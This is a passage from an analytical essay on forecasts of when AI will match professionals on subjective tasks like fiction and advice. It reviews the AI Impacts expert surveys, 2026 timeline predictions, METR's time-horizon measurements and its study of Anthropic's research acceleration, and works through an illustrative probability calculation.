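Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led three surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017), had 352 respondents, 21% of those contacted. The 2022 survey, reported in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), had 738 respondents, or 17%. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the researchers recruited from six publication venues instead of two and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, or 15%.

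Two of the milestones concern subjective work. One is a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, delivered as a complete audio file, and the other is a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. Neither has to become an actual hit. The 2023 respondents estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

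The researchers asked only some of the respondents about each milestone. In 2016, 38 people answered the question about the song and 27 answered the one about the novel. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
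|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel or story | 2049 | about 2038 | about 2030 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The later dates for the novel come from The Decoder and AI Impacts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that put the bestseller at 2034.

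### All tasks and all occupations

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Yet respondents in 2016 expected full automation of occupations 77 years after full automation of tasks. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey.

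Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made automation seem harder. They may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question excluded this.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Some of the 2023 respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. Since the format can double the number of years, the published dates are not precise enough to distinguish 2036 from 2046.

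The 2047 date also does not contradict the ten-year claim, because doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a far harder standard than matching them on subjective tasks.

### Which milestones AI has reached

The surveys' shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Scott Alexander graded them in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, though he admitted that when AI first achieved something is often a matter of opinion. The table gives the median forecast, which can differ by a few years from the averages above. Alexander judged the outcomes of the first four milestones, and the outcomes of the last three are as of December 2026.

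| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | reached in 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | reached in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | 2025 | reached in 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not reached by 2023 |
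| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | disputed |
| Bestselling novel or story | 2046 | 2032 | disputed |
| Publishable mathematical theorems, routinely and unaided | 2066 | 2037 | mostly reached; degree of independence disputed |

The 2016 respondents did well. They were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six, usually by only a few years. The 2022 respondents did much worse. By the time Alexander graded their predictions, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than predicted, and respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five others three months after it closed, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

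This comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 respondents. None of the dates they gave had arrived by 2023, so Alexander could only identify predictions that were too pessimistic. Even so, the respondents were badly wrong about what AI could already do.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. If "about six years" sounds right for a task that seems difficult but possible, people will give that answer in both 2016 and 2022, and the 2016 group may look wise by luck. The predicted dates partly fit this theory. The typical date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, whereas it would have stayed the same if nothing had changed respondents' minds.

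Whether AI has met the song milestone is disputed. An AI song topped a country sales chart in 2025, but that does not establish that it was good enough for the Top 40, as the milestone requires. It is even less clear whether AI has met the novel milestone. A short story would also count, and lay readers have preferred AI stories in several blind tests, but bestseller lists rank books, which those tests did not cover.

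The largest error was in mathematics. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Claude and Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years. The survey specified a solution "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided the work, so a strict judge might not count it. The proof is still much closer to the milestone than respondents expected AI to be by 2026.

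Respondents in all three surveys also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel before it proved publishable theorems, but it has made clearer progress on the theorems. This fits the evidence that models are easier to train on work a computer can check.

### Errors in both directions

Most early forecasts of human-level AI were too soon. Chalmers lists several, including the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine far cleverer than any person would exist by 2000. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that machines would be rapidly designing ever more intelligent machines by 2021, partly by extrapolating the speed of computers. He later abandoned that estimate. Computers did get faster, but nobody yet knew what software would make them that intelligent.

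Many later forecasts have been too cautious. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. AI already outperforms the average person on many tests but still fails at much ordinary work, and it may reach human level by 2040, sooner than he expected.

The researcher Eliza Kosoy was among the sceptics who set no date. In MIT School of Engineering's *When will AI be smart enough to outsmart people?*, from about 2018, she said of empathy and kindness, "I doubt AI will ever outsmart us." Five years later, health professionals rated ChatGPT's replies to patients as far more empathetic than doctors' replies. Kosoy could fairly answer that sounding kind is different from being kind, but AI had overtaken at least those doctors in the ratings.

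The largest errors are similar in size whether the prediction was too early or too late. Computers met the prediction for chess 29 years late and the one for Turing's test 25 years late, while the Riemann hypothesis was resolved 24 years before the date that AI researchers gave for such problems. Each error is more than twice the ten years in the claim about subjective tasks. The failure of earlier ten-year predictions is therefore a reason to doubt anyone's confidence in 2036, but not to expect a later date.

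Simon and Newell were predicting the abilities of machines that could barely play chess, whereas the ten-year claim starts from AI that already matches some human writers on short pieces in blind tests. Predicting that AI will match more writers on such pieces therefore requires less guesswork than theirs did. AI has no comparable record of writing good novels or showing good research judgement, so predicting that it will do so is more speculative.

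## Current forecasts of when parity will arrive

The best-known forecasts of 2026 give dates for broad milestones, such as AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, rather than for parity in fiction, humour or advice. Such a forecast supports the ten-year claim only if its milestone includes subjective work, and even then only weakly unless the forecaster has evidence about such work.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

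The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest forecasts for two milestones. All the forecasters expect the first, a superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters give the second milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

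The second milestone is a far higher standard than parity, and by definition it would include novels and advice. But the group reached its dates by extrapolating progress in coding and AI research, not in fiction.

Anthropic's forecast is unusual in mentioning fiction. The company predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described as able to "write extremely good novels", among other things. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged the prediction unlikely to come true.

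In 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test", in which AI would have to derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911. This tests the kind of creativity he thinks AI still lacks, but a program could fail it and still write stories that people enjoy.

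Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Most people cannot write a publishable story, so Minimal AGI could arrive without AI matching professional writers.

In the same month, Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

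### Sceptics and later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is equally likely to come before or after 2040. He discussed his reasons with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree most about a possible feedback loop in which AI finds ways to get more out of the same computers and data, and the improved AI then finds more. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that this will produce extreme superintelligence within about three years. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20% because he thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify a higher figure.

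Kokotajlo replied that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027. He expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. Such progress would help with subjective tasks only if the automated researchers could tell which methods produced better stories or advice, which would still require people's reactions or a reliable substitute.

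Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is compatible with the ten-year claim, because parity on subjective tasks is a much narrower milestone and could come years earlier. A 2040 median also leaves a considerable chance of full automation by 2036.

Other sceptics dispute the direction of progress without giving a date. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He thinks people are mistaking the autonomous pursuit of goals for intelligence. Even plants and insects pursue goals autonomously, he argues, whereas intelligence is general-purpose and suited to its surroundings. If he is right, AI could become extremely good at work that can be checked while its judgement stays poor. The results reported so far partly fit this, but they don't show that the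 imbalance will last until 2036.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects AI to affect society much as earlier technologies did, unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, interrupts the pattern. Because his argument is about jobs, it would hold even if AI outperformed humans in every blind comparison.

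Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed in March 2025 thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Even if they are right, and Mastroianni is right that a breakthrough is necessary, parity could still arrive by 2036 if somebody finds better methods. The survey also predates the advances of 2026.

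| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Method | Includes subjective tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | replaces the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 | trends in coding and AI research | research judgement |
| AI Futures Project | beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | same | yes |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI" | early 2027 | company's expectation | yes, including novels |
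| Legg | typical human thinking | 65% before 2028 | personal judgement | yes, at an ordinary person's level |
| Sentinel | superhuman AI | about 2028 | forecasters' judgement | depends on the tasks meant |
| Hassabis | human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 | personal judgement | yes |
| Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 | argument that AI will speed up AI research | yes, if fully general |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 | doubts about the feedback loop | yes, along with much else |

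Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. But people who expect rapid progress will look accurate after any 18 months of it, and the same leaders might look worse after a slow period.

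The AI Futures Project's record shows how quickly forecasts can change. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's November forecast relied mainly on one new outside study of Anthropic.

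### Task length and doubling times

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, produced both that study and a widely used measure of progress called the time horizon. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon may itself finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

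The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates for several models.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. Since o1, it has doubled about every 3.4 months.

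Forecasts based on this measure assume that the doubling continues. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings beyond 12 hours. If each doubling takes four months, models will reach that length in about August 2028, and if each takes six months, in about October 2029.

The forecast doesn't depend much on the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon error of that size moves the forecast by only about five months.

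Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear how long a task AI must be able to complete (its "time horizon") before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how many times as fast AI makes programmers, subtract 1, and extrapolate from how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast one year and twice as fast the next, the remainder would have doubled from 0.5 to 1. If the trend continued, they would be three times as fast after another year and five times as fast the year after that.

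### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

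The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or the company tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

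METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The study is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up some research, but it did not measure whether Claude's stories or advice were improving twice as fast.

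### The role given to research taste

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with its most aggressive settings. They therefore kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

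Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same amount of computing, so taste matters even after AI has automated all the coding. One of the simpler forecasting methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, which puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.

The model estimates taste from the speed of progress instead of measuring it. In the typical simulated future that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with direct tests, in which the newest AI models did about as well as chance at choosing between research proposals. Those tests were small and covered only AI safety, so they don't refute the model. But AI could also have sped up research without good taste,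 by writing code faster and trying more ideas.

The same possibility complicates the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. A company might replace its human researchers with AI that has mediocre taste but can test thousands of ideas a day. Such AI would meet the definition of a superhuman researcher without being any better at choosing a project whose value takes ten years to emerge.

### Extending the trend to work without checkable answers

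Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in AI progress on several measures, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Even within software, AI time horizons already differ greatly by type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies.

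*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much bigger gap. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had estimated from test scores, both for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His results probably differ from Redwood Research's partly because he used these estimates instead of METR's own measurements.

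A constant gap would matter little by 2036, because closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. However, Naam found that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A slower doubling time would matter far more than a constant gap. Getting from one-hour to 2,000-hour tasks takes 11 doublings, or less than four years at four months each but 11 years at a year each.

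METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

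Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". Nobody can calculate a doubling time from these grades because the size of the steps between them is unknown. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

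Task length is also a poor measure of difficulty for much subjective work. A good poem and a bad one can both take ten minutes to write. In the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

Extrapolating success rates instead gives results that depend heavily on the dates chosen. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.17% in June 2026, and then to 15.8% about a month later. The log-odds (the measure used earlier for the fiction contests) rose by 0.53 in the first eight months and by 1.46 in the last month. AI would succeed on half the projects in about mid-2030 if the trend of the first eight months continued, or in early 2027 if the trend of all nine months did. The later models also had better software and bigger budgets, so neither date is a serious forecast.

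There is even less of a trend in fiction. Lay readers already preferred some AI writing in 2024, and the biggest improvement in trained readers' opinion of AI writing came from fine-tuning an old model. Progress on checkable tasks gives some reason to expect better writing and judgement, since part of the skill carries over, but it doesn't show when AI will match humans.

### A probability worked through

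The following numbers are invented to show how much each assumption matters. "Generally capable AI" here means AI that does most well-specified computer work as well as skilled people do. Suppose that:

- the chance of generally capable AI by the end of 2036 is 80%
- if it arrives, the chance that AI also matches professionals on most subjective tasks by then is 80%
- if it does not arrive, the chance of that parity is 30%, since developers might still train models specifically for subjective work

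The total chance of parity is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64 + 0.06 = 70%

The next table changes only the second number.

| Chance of parity if generally capable AI arrives | Total chance of parity by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 82% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 14% |

Two people can agree completely about the future of coding and mathematics and still give totals of 82% and 14%. Lowering the first number, the chance of generally capable AI, from 80% to 50% has less effect, reducing the total only from 70% to 55%. Someone who thinks general capability makes no difference to subjective skill would set the second and third numbers equal, and then the first would not affect the total.

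The forecasts in this section are mostly evidence about the first number. Evidence about the second comes from experiments in training models on subjective work and from blind comparisons with professionals. The second number also depends on the task. It should be close to 100% for short stories judged by lay readers, because AI has already matched some professionals at this, and much lower for choosing research projects that take years to show results.

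A forecaster could instead define generally capable AI to include subjective skill, as Hassabis's definition seems to. The second number would then be 100%, but trends in checkable work would no longer be enough to justify 80% for the first.

### What could delay parity

Developers have relied on rapid growth in computing power, which may not continue. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless research done by AI made up for it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that is a much shorter period than the decade in question.

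Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR's study appeared amid calls for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Following their advice would probably make AI milestones arrive later than the dates they forecast.

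A pause on building more powerful models would delay parity on some subjective tasks more than others. Writers and small companies could still fine-tune existing models on fiction cheaply. The delay would probably be longer for research judgement, if it depends on abilities that only stronger models will have.

A shortage of expert judgements may cause the delay that is hardest to avoid. Faster computers do not speed up an editor's reading of a novel or a ten-year research project. If it takes five years to learn whether a project was a good choice, developers can collect only two rounds of results by the end of 2036. They could train on choices made in 2010 or 2015, but a model trained on later text may have memorized which projects succeeded. To prevent this, they would have to train a model only on text from before each choice, as Hassabis's Einstein Test would do with a cutoff of 1911.
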